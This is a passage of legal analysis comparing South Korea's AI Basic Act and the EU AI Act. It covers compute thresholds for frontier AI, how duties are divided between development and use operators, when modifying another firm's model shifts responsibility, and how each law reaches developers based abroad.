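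CCIA objected that attaching the threshold to systems mixes up the compute used for training, fine-tuning and deployment. The Act refers to computation "for learning", which should at least exclude the compute a product uses to answer customers. Fine-tuning is harder to exclude because it is a form of learning. If a US developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a Korean firm fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, the resulting system's training compute would total 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither company reached the threshold alone.

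### Does each product count separately?

Training compute is measured for a model, but Article 32 applies the safety duty to AI systems. This can be read in two ways. On the *model reading*, "AI system" loosely means the trained model and whatever the developer supplies around it. On the *product reading*, every product that contains a model above the threshold is itself an AI system above the threshold, and Article 32 covers it if it also meets the conditions on technology and effects.

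Suppose the US developer's base model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, is state of the art, and could cause widespread harm. The two readings give these results:

| | Model reading | Product reading |
|---|---|---|
| The base model, offered through an API | Covered | Covered |
| The US developer's own chatbot | Part of the same assessment | Needs its own assessment |
| The Korean firm's general chat assistant | Not covered separately | Covered separately if it could itself have broad and significant effects |
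| A recipe app that uses the same model | Not covered separately | Probably not covered, because its effects are too limited |

The ordinary meaning of the words supports the product reading. A chat assistant is an AI-based system, and the cumulative computation for its learning includes all the computation used to train its model. The decree's other conditions also fit products. In Park's account, the system must "utilize" state-of-the-art technology, which naturally describes a product that contains a powerful model. The effects on life, safety and rights depend largely on what people can do with the finished system. Some commentators write as if the duty applied to the product. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* applies it to operators "using" systems above the threshold, and ITIF applies it to operators that "develop or provide" them.

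CCIA read the draft this way and warned that it would force companies to repeat risk assessments for several systems built on one model. It asked MSIT to replace "systems" with "base models" and to exclude fine-tuned versions explicitly. The Business Software Alliance, another industry group, asked for the high-impact duties to apply to systems rather than models, according to Park. MSIT therefore knew about the distinction, and the final decree still refers to systems. But this is weak evidence that MSIT intended to cover every product, because the Act itself says "AI system" and a decree that sets an article's threshold is a poor place to change what the article regulates.

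Other articles of the Act suggest that the threshold applies to models. Article 34 applies to operators that provide "high-impact AI or a product or service using it". High-impact AI is defined as a kind of AI system, so this wording distinguishes a system from a product that uses it. Article 31 has similar wording for generative AI. Article 32 mentions the AI system but leaves out products and services that use it. If the legislators had wanted the frontier duty to cover every such product, they could have used the same phrase there. Park makes the same distinction, recommending separate rules for "underlying AI systems" and for AI-enabled products and services. In that usage, an AI system is much closer to what the EU calls a model.

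The guideline is the best evidence for reading the threshold as applying to models. According to ZwillGen, it places the duties on the developer that trained the AI, and a downstream company can become responsible if it substantially modifies the system. That rule would make little sense if the Korean firm's assistant were already a covered system for which the firm was responsible. If the US developer were responsible for the assistant instead, it would have to assess every product its clients build, including products it has never seen. Park's comparison of the two laws also assigns the Korean safety duties to developers, and lists Articles 53 and 55, the EU's duties for model providers, as their counterpart. The guideline does take some account of products, since the changes that can shift responsibility include putting the AI to a high-impact use or deploying it more widely.

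The small number of systems expected to be covered also supports the model reading. Park writes that the frontier rules target only a small group of developers, and Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* predicts that they will reach a very limited set of advanced models. Asia Business Daily also counts models. On the product reading, the number could be much larger, because any Korean start-up offering a capable general assistant built on a leading US model might have a covered system. MSIT has tried to keep the Act's burden on industry small, so it would be strange for it to create so many duties without mentioning them.

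Individual commentators' word choices deserve less weight, because several use "model" and "system" for the same thing. ZwillGen explains when "an AI model" is subject to the rules, then refers to the compute used to train "the system". The ZdNet Korea article by 김 describes the regulated object as a system under a subheading about the size of the model. Park says the decree applies to AI systems, but also that "models" meeting its criteria must comply. This mixed usage suggests that many readers have not seen a practical difference between the two, which better fits the reading that the threshold applies to models.

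The model reading is more convincing, and a company following the guideline should treat the base model as the main object of Article 32. But MSIT's guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge could give more weight to the word "system" in the Act. This risk would be greatest for a product that makes a frontier model much more dangerous without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to hacking tools and letting it act without supervision.

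Even if the threshold applies to the model, the word "system" could affect whether the US developer's AI meets the condition on effects. The EU ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. In Korea, the developer could argue that its filters and monitoring are part of the system and make it unlikely to cause broad and significant harm. MSIT could reply that the condition concerns what the AI has the potential to do, as ZwillGen describes it, and that safeguards belong in the later step of mitigating risk. MSIT's reply makes more sense for a safety law, because otherwise a developer could use its safeguards to avoid having to assess whether they work.

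## Who is an AI business operator in South Korea, and which of them owes the safety duties?

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act places its safety duties on "an AI business operator". Article 2(7) defines this as a company, organisation, individual or public body that does business related to the AI industry as a development operator, a use operator or both. A *development operator* develops AI and provides it. A *use operator* uses AI provided by a development operator to provide AI products or services. Article 2(8) defines a *user* as anyone who receives an AI product or service. Article 2(9) defines an *affected person* as anyone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights are significantly affected by such a product or service.

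The Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2026) gives examples of who counts as an AI business operator in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업*, a briefing for the content industry. Naver, which makes the HyperCLOVA models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are development operators. Wrtn Technologies, whose writing service runs on AI models, can count as a use operator. A YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is only a user and has no duties under the Act.

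Companies can be users too. In another of the firm's examples, one company develops technology that makes actors look younger, and a second adapts it into a service for film-makers. The first is a development operator and the second is a use operator. The studio that buys the service is a user, even though it sells the resulting film. The film's viewers fit none of the categories.

In the running example, the US developer is a development operator and the Korean firm is a use operator. The firm's customers, including companies whose staff use the assistant at work, are users. English translations can obscure these roles. The version CCIA quotes calls the use operator a "deployer", but in the EU that term means someone who uses an AI system in their own work. In EU terms, the Korean firm would be a provider.

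### Which operator the safety duties bind

The Act itself rarely distinguishes between the two kinds of operator. It imposes nearly all its duties on AI business operators in general, and MSIT has divided them up through its rules and guidelines. Park compares the result with the EU AI Act:

| Duty | Who owes it in Korea, according to MSIT | Who owes the nearest EU duty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that a product uses AI | Use operator | Provider or deployer, depending on the case |
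| Label or mark AI-generated content | Use operator | Deployer for visible labels, provider for machine-readable marks |
| Check whether AI is high-impact | Development operator | Provider |
| Manage the risks of high-impact AI | Both | Mainly the provider |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | Use operator | Deployer |
| Ensure the safety of frontier AI | Development operator | Provider of the model |

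Under this division, the US developer owes the frontier safety duties and the Korean firm does not. But the last row has a weaker legal basis than its EU counterpart. The EU AI Act itself names the provider of the model, while Korea's Article 32 names any AI business operator. The provision that lets the minister specify how operators carry out the duties does not mention choosing which operators owe them.

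Article 32 also does not specify whether the operator must have trained the system, supplied it or built something on it. Article 34, by contrast, applies to an operator "when providing" high-impact AI.

A court would have to fill this gap, and MSIT's guidelines would not bind it. The court could well agree with the ministry, because Article 32 requires operators to identify and reduce risks throughout the AI lifecycle, and only the developer is involved at the start.

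The same phrase also supports a wider reading. In *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026), MSIT's guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators, the lifecycle runs from development through deployment and operation to disposal. If the Korean firm runs downloaded weights on its own servers, only the Korean firm can watch for accidents there. A court might therefore hold that both it and the US developer owe the duty, each for the stages it controls. The legislators' choice of the general term "AI business operator" would support that result.

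MSIT is unlikely to bring such a case, because it would have to order a use operator to do something its own guideline assigns to someone else. The question seems more likely to arise if a developer contests a corrective order, or if someone harmed by an assistant sues the firm that offered it. For now, the Korean firm can reasonably follow the guideline, but doing so does not guarantee immunity.

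For high-impact AI, the division of duties has a firmer basis because the Enforcement Decree sets out part of it. Under Article 27 of the decree, a use operator counts as having taken the main risk-management, explanation and user-protection measures if its supplier has already taken them and the use operator has not significantly changed the system's functions. If the supplier has taken only some of the measures, the use operator counts as having taken only those. It can also ask the development operator for the material it needs, and the development operator must try to cooperate. These rules refer only to the duties in Article 34 of the Act, so a use operator could not rely on them to meet any duties a court found it also owed under Article 32.

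### Why MSIT treats business customers as users

To be a use operator, a company must use AI that someone else has provided, and it must itself provide an AI product or service. According to Park, many people focused on the first requirement and assumed that "use operator" was the Korean name for an EU deployer. On that reading, a bank that bought software for assessing loans would be a use operator.

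MSIT gives more weight to the second part. According to Park, the ministry's guideline on identifying high-impact AI describes use operators as companies that provide users with products that have AI functions, or with services through which users can use AI. Companies are not use operators if they use AI internally to develop what they sell, or if they sell something AI has generated. The second exclusion explains why the film studio is only a user.

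MSIT does not treat a business as an AI business operator merely for using AI at work, because it wanted to avoid burdening every industry. Otherwise, a builder who wrote quotes with a chatbot might become an AI business operator and have to label the quotes. MSIT's reading has support in the text of the law, because a builder provides building work, not an AI service.

Park also sees the influence of MSIT's history as a telecommunications regulator. Telecoms law protects customers, including business customers, from network operators that may have great power over them. Park argues that AI developers and resellers rarely have such power over the companies that buy from them, and that ordinary contracts can protect those companies. A large hospital group, for example, can negotiate with a start-up that sells it diagnostic software.

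MSIT's guidance is not entirely consistent. The operator-duty guideline includes a question from a company that bought a system from a developer and "merely operates" it. MSIT answers that use operators also need a risk-management plan, though they can adopt the developer's measures if they have not significantly changed the system. This answer conflicts with the narrow definition unless the company offers the system to others rather than using it only for its own work.

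### Four parties in a hiring decision

Park illustrates the consequences of the narrow definition with an example about hiring software. One company develops the software, a second resells it unchanged, a third uses it to choose staff, and a person applies to the third company for a job.

| Party | Position under the EU AI Act | Position under MSIT's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider, with duties | Development operator and use operator, with duties |
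| Reseller | Distributor, with lighter duties | Use operator, with duties |
| Hiring company | Deployer, with duties | User, whom the operators must protect |
| Job applicant | Affected person, whom the provider and deployer must protect | Affected person, with little direct protection |

The EU places duties on the hiring company, while Korea requires other companies to protect the hiring company. According to Park's summary of the guideline, the Korean rules for high-impact AI apply here only if the hiring is fully automated. The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so for now the comparison is more about how the two laws are designed than how they affect applicants.

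The Korean Act does cover the applicant in Article 35, which concerns the effect of high-impact AI on people's fundamental rights. But the article only requires operators to "endeavor" to assess this effect, and MSIT cannot issue an order or a fine if they do not. Under MSIT's reading, the assessment falls to the developer and the reseller, who may never meet an applicant or know how the hiring company uses the scores. Park calls the result "imaginary assessments" of possible uses.

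Other sectors show the same pattern. Park's examples of users include hospitals, railway companies and nuclear plant operators, while patients, passengers and people living near the plants are affected persons. The operator-duty guideline includes a sample reply to a user who asks why diagnostic software found a high risk of disease. The reply advises weighing the software's result against the patient's other clinical information before the final decision. It seems to be written for a doctor, although the diagnosis affects the patient more.

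Park notes that MSIT's guideline also recommends considering affected persons when the AI does not directly affect the user. This recommendation helps applicants and patients if companies follow it, but Park finds no basis for it in the Act, which refers to protecting users. It also leaves companies unsure whether to follow the Act's wording or its apparent purpose.

### Objections from Park and from industry

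Park's main objection is that MSIT has given developers duties that only the company using the AI can perform well. In the operator-duty guideline, MSIT asks development operators to monitor high-impact AI in operation, respond to problems, collect feedback, carry out regular checks and arrange training. The developer of the hiring software may not have access to the hiring company's decisions. The EU divides this work by requiring the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer to assign people to do so.

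Resellers have a similar problem. An EU distributor mainly checks that a system has the required conformity marking and acts if it learns of a fault. In Korea, a reseller is a use operator and shares duties such as monitoring and human oversight. Many resellers are start-ups, and the customers they must protect may be much larger. The decree credits resellers for measures a supplier has already taken, which should reduce their work considerably, at least if they leave the product unchanged.

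Park points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot easily inform or train use operators it does not know, such as companies that download the model from a public repository. The operator-duty guideline partly addresses this by advising companies that use open-source models to rely on the published documentation, test the model's inputs and outputs, and watch for security updates. It does not expressly release the original developer from its duties.

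Under the operator-duty guideline, a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system has significantly changed the model's purpose and becomes the development operator for that system. If the Korean firm turned its chat assistant into a fully automated hiring tool, it would therefore take on the developer's role. Park's further objection, that neither the Act nor the guidelines provide a rule for reassigning roles when a company changes a system or its purpose, therefore goes too far. However, the guideline's rule is only guidance, and it does not settle which duties the US developer would keep.

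To fix this, Park proposes reading "use operator" to mean deployers and to exclude developers and resellers. This would suit a law modelled on the EU's, and a court could adopt it. But it fits poorly with Article 2(7), which requires a use operator to provide an AI product or service. Wrtn plainly provides an AI service, but a hiring company provides jobs. MSIT's reading therefore fits the text better, though Park's would protect applicants better.

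The definition of a use operator could also affect who owes the safety duties in Article 32, which applies to AI business operators and names no narrower group. If a court counted companies that use AI in their own work as use operators, they would become AI business operators. Under MSIT's narrow definition, a company that only uses a frontier model can argue that it is not an operator at all, as well as that the safety duties belong to developers.

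Before MSIT completed the decree, industry groups asked it to define roles more clearly. According to Park, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sought clearer definitions of users and operators as early as 2021. In October 2025 the alliance asked the ministry to avoid ambiguity about the responsibilities of developers and deployers.

In its more specific 2025 submission, CCIA asked for "user" to mean only the end user who receives the final product, not a company that integrates AI into its own services. It also asked MSIT to make deployers, by which it meant companies that integrate AI into a service for end users, primarily responsible for telling people about AI and for managing high-impact risks. In the running example, the deployer is the Korean firm.

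CCIA rightly noted that a foreign developer may not see how a client presents its model to the public, but MSIT did not adopt the wording CCIA proposed for high-impact AI. The final decree still requires AI business operators in general to publish the main points of their risk management, except for trade secrets.

### A bank that builds its own loan software

Under MSIT's narrow definition, the vendor is still responsible when a company buys AI, but a company that builds AI for its own use has no vendor. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, warned about this at a public seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026.

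Kang's example was a financial company that develops its own AI and uses it to assess loan applications. The company could argue that it is not a development operator, because it does not provide the AI to anyone, and that it is not a use operator, because it provides loans rather than an AI product or service. If both arguments succeeded, it would have none of the duties of an AI business operator, including the duty to tell applicants about the AI. Kang stressed that people need to know that AI is assessing them before they can challenge a decision or seek redress.

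Kang called for clearer rules to prevent the interpretation that such a company is exempt, and did not claim that it is. A good argument against the exemption is that the Act lists loan assessment among its high-impact uses, and lenders are the companies that assess loans. It would also be odd if a lender could avoid the rules by building its own software when a vendor selling the same software would have to follow them. Still, both definitions depend on the word "provide", and a court might hesitate to impose duties on a company that fits neither.

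The EU AI Act largely avoids this problem, because a company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. Korean loan applicants may also have rights under other laws. The operator-duty guideline points to the Credit Information Act, which lets people seek an explanation of an automated credit assessment and object to it. The Personal Information Protection Act gives people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Neither law requires the bank to manage the risks of high-impact AI.

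The same argument could limit the frontier safety duties. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and used it only for its own research would develop AI without providing it. On a literal reading, the company would not be an AI business operator, so Article 32 would not apply however dangerous the model was. The equivalent dispute in the EU is about whether the developer has placed the model on the market, while in Korea it would be about whether the developer is an operator.

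### Item 34 and the plans to amend the Act

Within weeks of the Act taking effect, the government had accepted that it needed changes. In February 2026 the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy and MSIT published the final national AI Action Plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Item 34 describes the Act's regulatory provisions and the draft rules under them as insufficiently clear, fair, practical and consistent with international practice. The council had first considered delaying the Act, but settled for identifying changes to make after it took effect.

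Item 34 instructs MSIT to improve the decree and guidelines in consultation with the council. It also called for a body to prepare amendments by the middle of 2026, after which the ministry would take a draft to the National Assembly. Park lists the more detailed tasks. The changes to the decree and guidelines include:

- dividing "users" into groups according to how they use AI;
- excluding general-purpose models from the high-impact category;
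- identifying who is responsible after a significant modification;
- easing the duties of use operators.

The changes to the Act itself would go further. They would require operators to protect the affected person instead of the user, and would divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. They would also clarify how far a developer's responsibility extends down the supply chain. In the hiring example, the hiring company could then have its own duties towards the applicant.

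Item 34 closely matches Park's criticisms, but it is not independent support for them, because Park works with the council and chaired the academic subcommittee whose draft served as a prototype for the item. Korean civic groups have separately pushed in the same direction, calling in September 2025 for protection of the people AI affects. They generally want stricter rules than Park, who would initially limit mandatory impact assessments to public bodies to avoid a new burden on all industries.

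MSIT has set up a task force on amendments, though Park questioned how much of Item 34 would reach the final bill. The work was still under way in November 2026, when a ZDNet Korea headline reported that the government had promised to revise the Act to support business innovation. At the seminar where Kang spoke, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act still did not adequately divide responsibility between the companies that develop AI and those that operate it. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, but also wanted lawmakers to assess the economic and social effects of new rules before adopting them.

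Shin & Kim reported in February 2026 that a bill to amend the Network Act would require people who post AI-generated content to label it. The YouTuber who uses Sora could then have a labelling duty without becoming an AI business operator. For frontier safety, the most direct fix would be for Article 32 to name the responsible operator. This could be part of the general task of dividing duties among developers, distributors and deployers, but Park's specific proposals for changing operators' duties concern high-impact AI and transparency.

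## When does changing someone else's model make a firm responsible for it?

Most firms that build on a base model don't change its weights, but some train it further on their own data, producing a model that the original developer never tested and may never see. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can create a new model, but the Act does not specify when the firm that fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The Korean Act has no rule on modification. In both places, non-binding guidelines address the question. The EU guidelines base the answer mainly on how much compute the firm used, while the Korean guidelines base it on what the firm changed.

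### The EU's one-third test

The European Commission calls a firm that alters another company's model a "downstream modifier". Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The idea comes from general EU product guidance, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

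The formula C ≈ 6 · P · D shows what the test means in practice. If a firm retrains all of a model's parameters, P is the same for the original training and for the modification, so it cancels out:

modification compute / original compute ≈ (6 · P · d) / (6 · P · D) = d / D

Here d is the number of tokens the firm trains on and D is the number the original developer used. A firm that modifies a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally.

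Few firms have that much data or computing power. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published that April, had proposed much lower, fixed thresholds. A firm that used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a model would have owed the ordinary model duties. Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would also have owed the safety duties if the original model already posed systemic risk. The draft would also have treated the original developer's later training as a distinct model above similar thresholds. The final guidelines dropped this last proposal, so the compute test now applies only to downstream firms, as the law firm briefing *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025) points out.

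Who counts as making the change matters when a client fine-tunes a model through the developer's API. If the Commission regards the developer as making the change, the fine-tuned version is still the developer's model, and the client does not have to apply the one-third test. A firm that retrains downloaded weights cannot argue that the developer made the change.

### When the original figure is unknown

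Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

- If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The substitute is usually much stricter than the real test. For example, by the formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that knows both numbers can use up to a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, before it becomes a provider. If the developer discloses the model's size but nothing that would let a modifier estimate the compute, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train on only about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

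A firm planning a large modification therefore has good reason to get the original figure in writing, or at least enough information to estimate it. The substitute is more generous only in unusual cases, such as when the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk even though its training took less than 10^25 FLOP.

### What the new provider owes

A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification. Under recital 109, it can add a description of its changes and new sources of training data to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it used for the modification. If the firm is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative, unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

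This limit is sensible because the German firm could not describe training data it has never seen. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the US developer's own duties continue, so both companies may have to comply.

If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the significantly modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties in Article 55. Orrick and the Commission, in its FAQ, both summarise a modifier's duties as limited to the modification, but neither addresses systemic-risk models separately. The guidelines expressly apply this limit to documentation, copyright and training data, but do not repeat it for the safety duties.

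The April draft explicitly said the modifier would have to assess the modified model anew, using whatever information was available about the original. The final version should probably be read the same way. Suppose a firm gives a model extensive new training in chemistry. Whether the modified model could help someone make a weapon depends on its earlier training as well as the new material, so the firm has to test the whole model.

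### Crossing 10^25 FLOP through modification

A modification can also push an ordinary model over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another firm adds 3 × 10^24. This is 37.5% of the original compute, so the firm becomes a provider. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it includes the compute used to produce any existing weights a developer starts from. The modified model's total is therefore 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the firm must also meet the safety duties.

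If the firm adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still above the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^25, but the share falls to 31%, so the firm is not a provider on the compute test. The original developer has not crossed the threshold either, because its model's lifecycle includes only training that it did or commissioned. Neither company then has safety duties, although the law would presume systemic risk if one company had done all the training.

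The April draft would have closed this gap by making the modifier a systemic-risk provider if the two amounts together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier knew, or should have known, the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks. The section on modifiers in the final version omits this rule.

The gap is narrow for a single modification, because adding up to a third of the original compute can push a model past 10^25 FLOP only if the model started above 7.5 × 10^24. Several firms working in sequence could start with a smaller model. For example, if a model begins at 5 × 10^24 FLOP and three firms in turn each add 30% to the total, it ends up at about 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" in such a chain is the first one or the version each firm received. The Commission could still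 find one of these changes significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication.

### Korea's guideline on modified models

Article 32 of the Korean Act covers an AI system whose "cumulative" computation for learning reaches the threshold, without specifying who did the computing. The natural reading includes computation done by an earlier developer. A fine-tuned model keeps most of the abilities it gained in its original training, and if that training didn't count, two companies could avoid the law by splitting a training run between them. The EU's rule on existing weights gives the same result.

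The main argument against this reading is that a modifier may be unable to find out how much compute the original training used. Its hardware logs, one of the measuring methods Baker Botts lists, cover only its own chips, so it would have to estimate the rest from the model's size and training data. MSIT could reasonably accept a rough estimate, but ignoring the original training would leave out most of the compute.

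Counting compute only settles whether a modified model is above the threshold. To decide who is responsible for it, MSIT relies on its rules about development. According to ZwillGen, the decree and guidelines treat a company as developing AI if it creates the AI or modifies it in a way that significantly affects performance. For frontier AI, ZwillGen gives these examples of changes that can make a downstream company responsible:

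- retraining at least a third of the parameters;
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risk profile;
- changing the architecture;
- integrating the system with high-impact AI;
- changing the deployment environment so that the system has wider use.

ZwillGen wrote "retaining" a third of the parameters but almost certainly meant "retraining", because nearly every fine-tuned model retains far more than that.

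The Korean one-third threshold therefore measures something quite different from the EU's. In full fine-tuning, a firm adjusts all of a model's parameters, even if it trains on only a few thousand examples. The firm would exceed the Korean threshold with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the EU's. Another method uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, which can be less than 1% of the model's size. A firm using this method would stay below the Korean threshold, although it might change the model's behaviour just as much.

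The Korean rules also lack an equivalent of recital 109. Neither the Act nor the decree limits a modifier's safety duties to the change it made, so a Korean firm that became responsible for a frontier model could have to assess risks that arose from someone else's training.

These rules may still change. In August 2026, MSIT was still consulting on a draft notice about how to meet the Article 32 duties, and the Business Software Alliance asked the ministry to wait until work on revising the Act was complete.

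### Two modified models compared

The two approaches can give opposite answers for the same model. In the table, a firm either lightly fine-tunes a very large base model or gives a somewhat smaller one extensive extra training. Both examples assume that the firm offers the modified model in the EU and Korea and that the model meets Korea's conditions on technology and effects.

| | Light fine-tuning | Heavy further training |
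|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute used for the change | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Share of the original | 0.0125% | 22% |
| Is the firm a new model provider in the EU? | No | No, if it knows or can estimate the original compute |
| Result under the EU's April 2025 draft | Ordinary model duties | Ordinary and safety duties |
| Total compute | About 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
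| Was the base model above Korea's threshold? | Yes | No |
| Is the modified model above it? | Yes | Yes |
| Who is probably responsible in Korea? | The original developer, unless the change is substantial | The firm that did the further training |

A hundred H100 chips running at half their peak speed could do the light fine-tuning in about a week. They would have to run for about 51 years to pass the EU's one-third mark of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept its original compute figure secret, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and the firm would still be far below it. The US developer therefore remains the only provider with EU model duties.

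In Korea, the lightly tuned model is above the threshold because of the US developer's training. Whether the Korean firm becomes responsible depends on how it changed the model. If it trained a small add-on to make customer-service replies more polite, it probably would not be responsible. If it adjusted all the weights for the same purpose, it would pass the one-third-of-parameters mark. The firm would have a strong argument that a change in tone is not a substantial modification, but to accept it, MSIT would have to overlook one of the guideline's examples.

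In the EU, the outcome for the heavy training depends on whether the firm knows or can estimate the compute used to train the original model. If it does, its own training comes to 22% of that compute, well below the one-third threshold, and it has no model duties. If it doesn't, the substitute threshold applies. The firm's 2 × 10^25 FLOP is six times that threshold, so it would have to notify the Commission and assess systemic risk.

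In Korea, the second model passes the threshold only because of the further training. The firm that did this training is the obvious one to hold responsible, because only it developed a model above the threshold, and training on this scale would probably change the model's risks. If a court counted only the compute that the firm itself used, neither company would owe the safety duties.

### Cheap changes with large effects

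ITIF's objection to compute thresholds is especially strong against the EU test, because a little extra training can change a model a great deal. Fine-tuning a model with one trillion parameters on a thousand examples of 500 tokens each takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. If the original training took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 27 million times higher. Yet a small set of examples may be enough to teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Specialist data can also add an ability, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software, with far less than a third of the original training compute.

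Under the Commission's basic standard, a firm becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's systemic risk, and the compute figure is only an indication of this. The Commission could treat a firm as a provider if it stripped the safeguards from a frontier model and offered the result in Europe, even if it used less compute than that figure. But the FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, so a firm that had relied on that statement would have good reason to object.

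The Commission defends the high threshold mainly as protecting innovation. A Commission spokesperson noted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. If fine-tuning a model always made a firm a provider, thousands of small firms might have to produce documentation for minor changes, and the AI Office would have to supervise them all.

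In its guidelines, the Commission also considers that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third mark will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider should anticipate smaller changes. On that reading, a developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model should judge the risks of publication on the assumption that somebody will train away the model's refusals. The developer can test the model before releasing it, and is much easier for a regulator to find than an anonymous user who uploads a modified version.

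This is a good reason to start with the original developer, but it doesn't apply when the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, because its developer has no duty to assess systemic risks. And once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot stop a modification it failed to anticipate. In the April draft, the AI Office assumed that no existing downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk, which is hard to reconcile with how cheaply a firm can remove safeguards.

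Williams, Schuett and Anderljung reach a similar position in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). They argue that downstream developers can increase risks and pose a distinct problem for policymakers. They recommend voluntary guidance for these firms and regulation that requires upstream developers to reduce the risks of later modification. They leave open whether downstream developers will need regulation of their own, and suggest criteria that could single out a subset of them.

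Their comparisons with other industries include the certification of aircraft modifications. An AI equivalent could require a firm that fine-tunes a frontier model to repeat the relevant safety tests, but not to document the whole model. This would focus on the effects of the modification, though someone would still have to decide which changes are serious enough to need the tests.

On this point, Korea's guideline is better than the EU's numerical test, because fine-tuning that changes a model's risk profile can shift responsibility however little compute it uses. But firms cannot easily tell in advance what counts as a change in risk profile, and the guideline's parameter-count test can also cover harmless changes. The rule also applies only if the modified model meets all three conditions for frontier AI, so a firm that removed the safeguards from a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25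 FLOP would have no duties under Article 32.

### Changing a system's name or purpose

The EU has a separate rule for changes to AI *systems*. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
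- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Compute is irrelevant under Article 25. Suppose a Munich insurer buys the German firm's chat assistant and writes a few sentences instructing it to rank job applicants. This changes the system's purpose, so the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the model's weights. A firm that retrained the base model with half its original compute and offered a general chat assistant would become a model provider, but Article 25 would not apply.

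The two rules also treat the original company differently. Under Article 25, the German firm would stop being the provider of the insurer's version of the system. It would still have to supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly said that its assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system. Under the rules for models, the US developer remains responsible for its original model whatever others do with it. Article 25 will have little practical effect on hiring tools until the postponed high-risk duties apply.

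Under Korea's nearest counterpart, a use operator that fundamentally changes high-impact AI also becomes a development operator and takes on both sets of duties. According to ZwillGen, whether a change is fundamental depends on how closely the system still resembles the original, including whether its purpose has changed and whether the original developer could have foreseen the change. But the rule applies to companies that are already operators, so a Korean insurer that repurposed a chat assistant only for its own hiring could still claim to be a user rather than an operator.

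## How does each law reach a developer based abroad?

The US developer in the running example can do business in Europe and South Korea without an office in either, by answering API requests from data centres at home or by putting its weights online for anyone to download. Both laws can still apply to it, the EU law if the model has reached the Union market and the Korean law if the developer's conduct abroad affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

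### Placing a model on the Union market

The EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, wherever they are based. *Article 2 Scope*, which reproduces the provision, gives no minimum size or number of customers.

In the European Commission's examples, a developer places a model on the market just by uploading it to a public repository that offers it for download in the EU. The developer is then the provider, even if another company hosts the repository. Some internal use counts too, so a New York bank that used its own model to assess loan applications from Spain could be a provider in the EU without supplying the model to anyone.

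For AI systems, Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Suppose the Korean firm sells its assistant only in Korea, and a consultancy in Seoul uses it to write a report for a client in Frankfurt. The Act could then apply to both the firm and the consultancy, although their duties would depend on the kind of system. Article 2 has no such rule for models, so the report alone would not make the US developer a model provider in the EU.

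### The authorised representative

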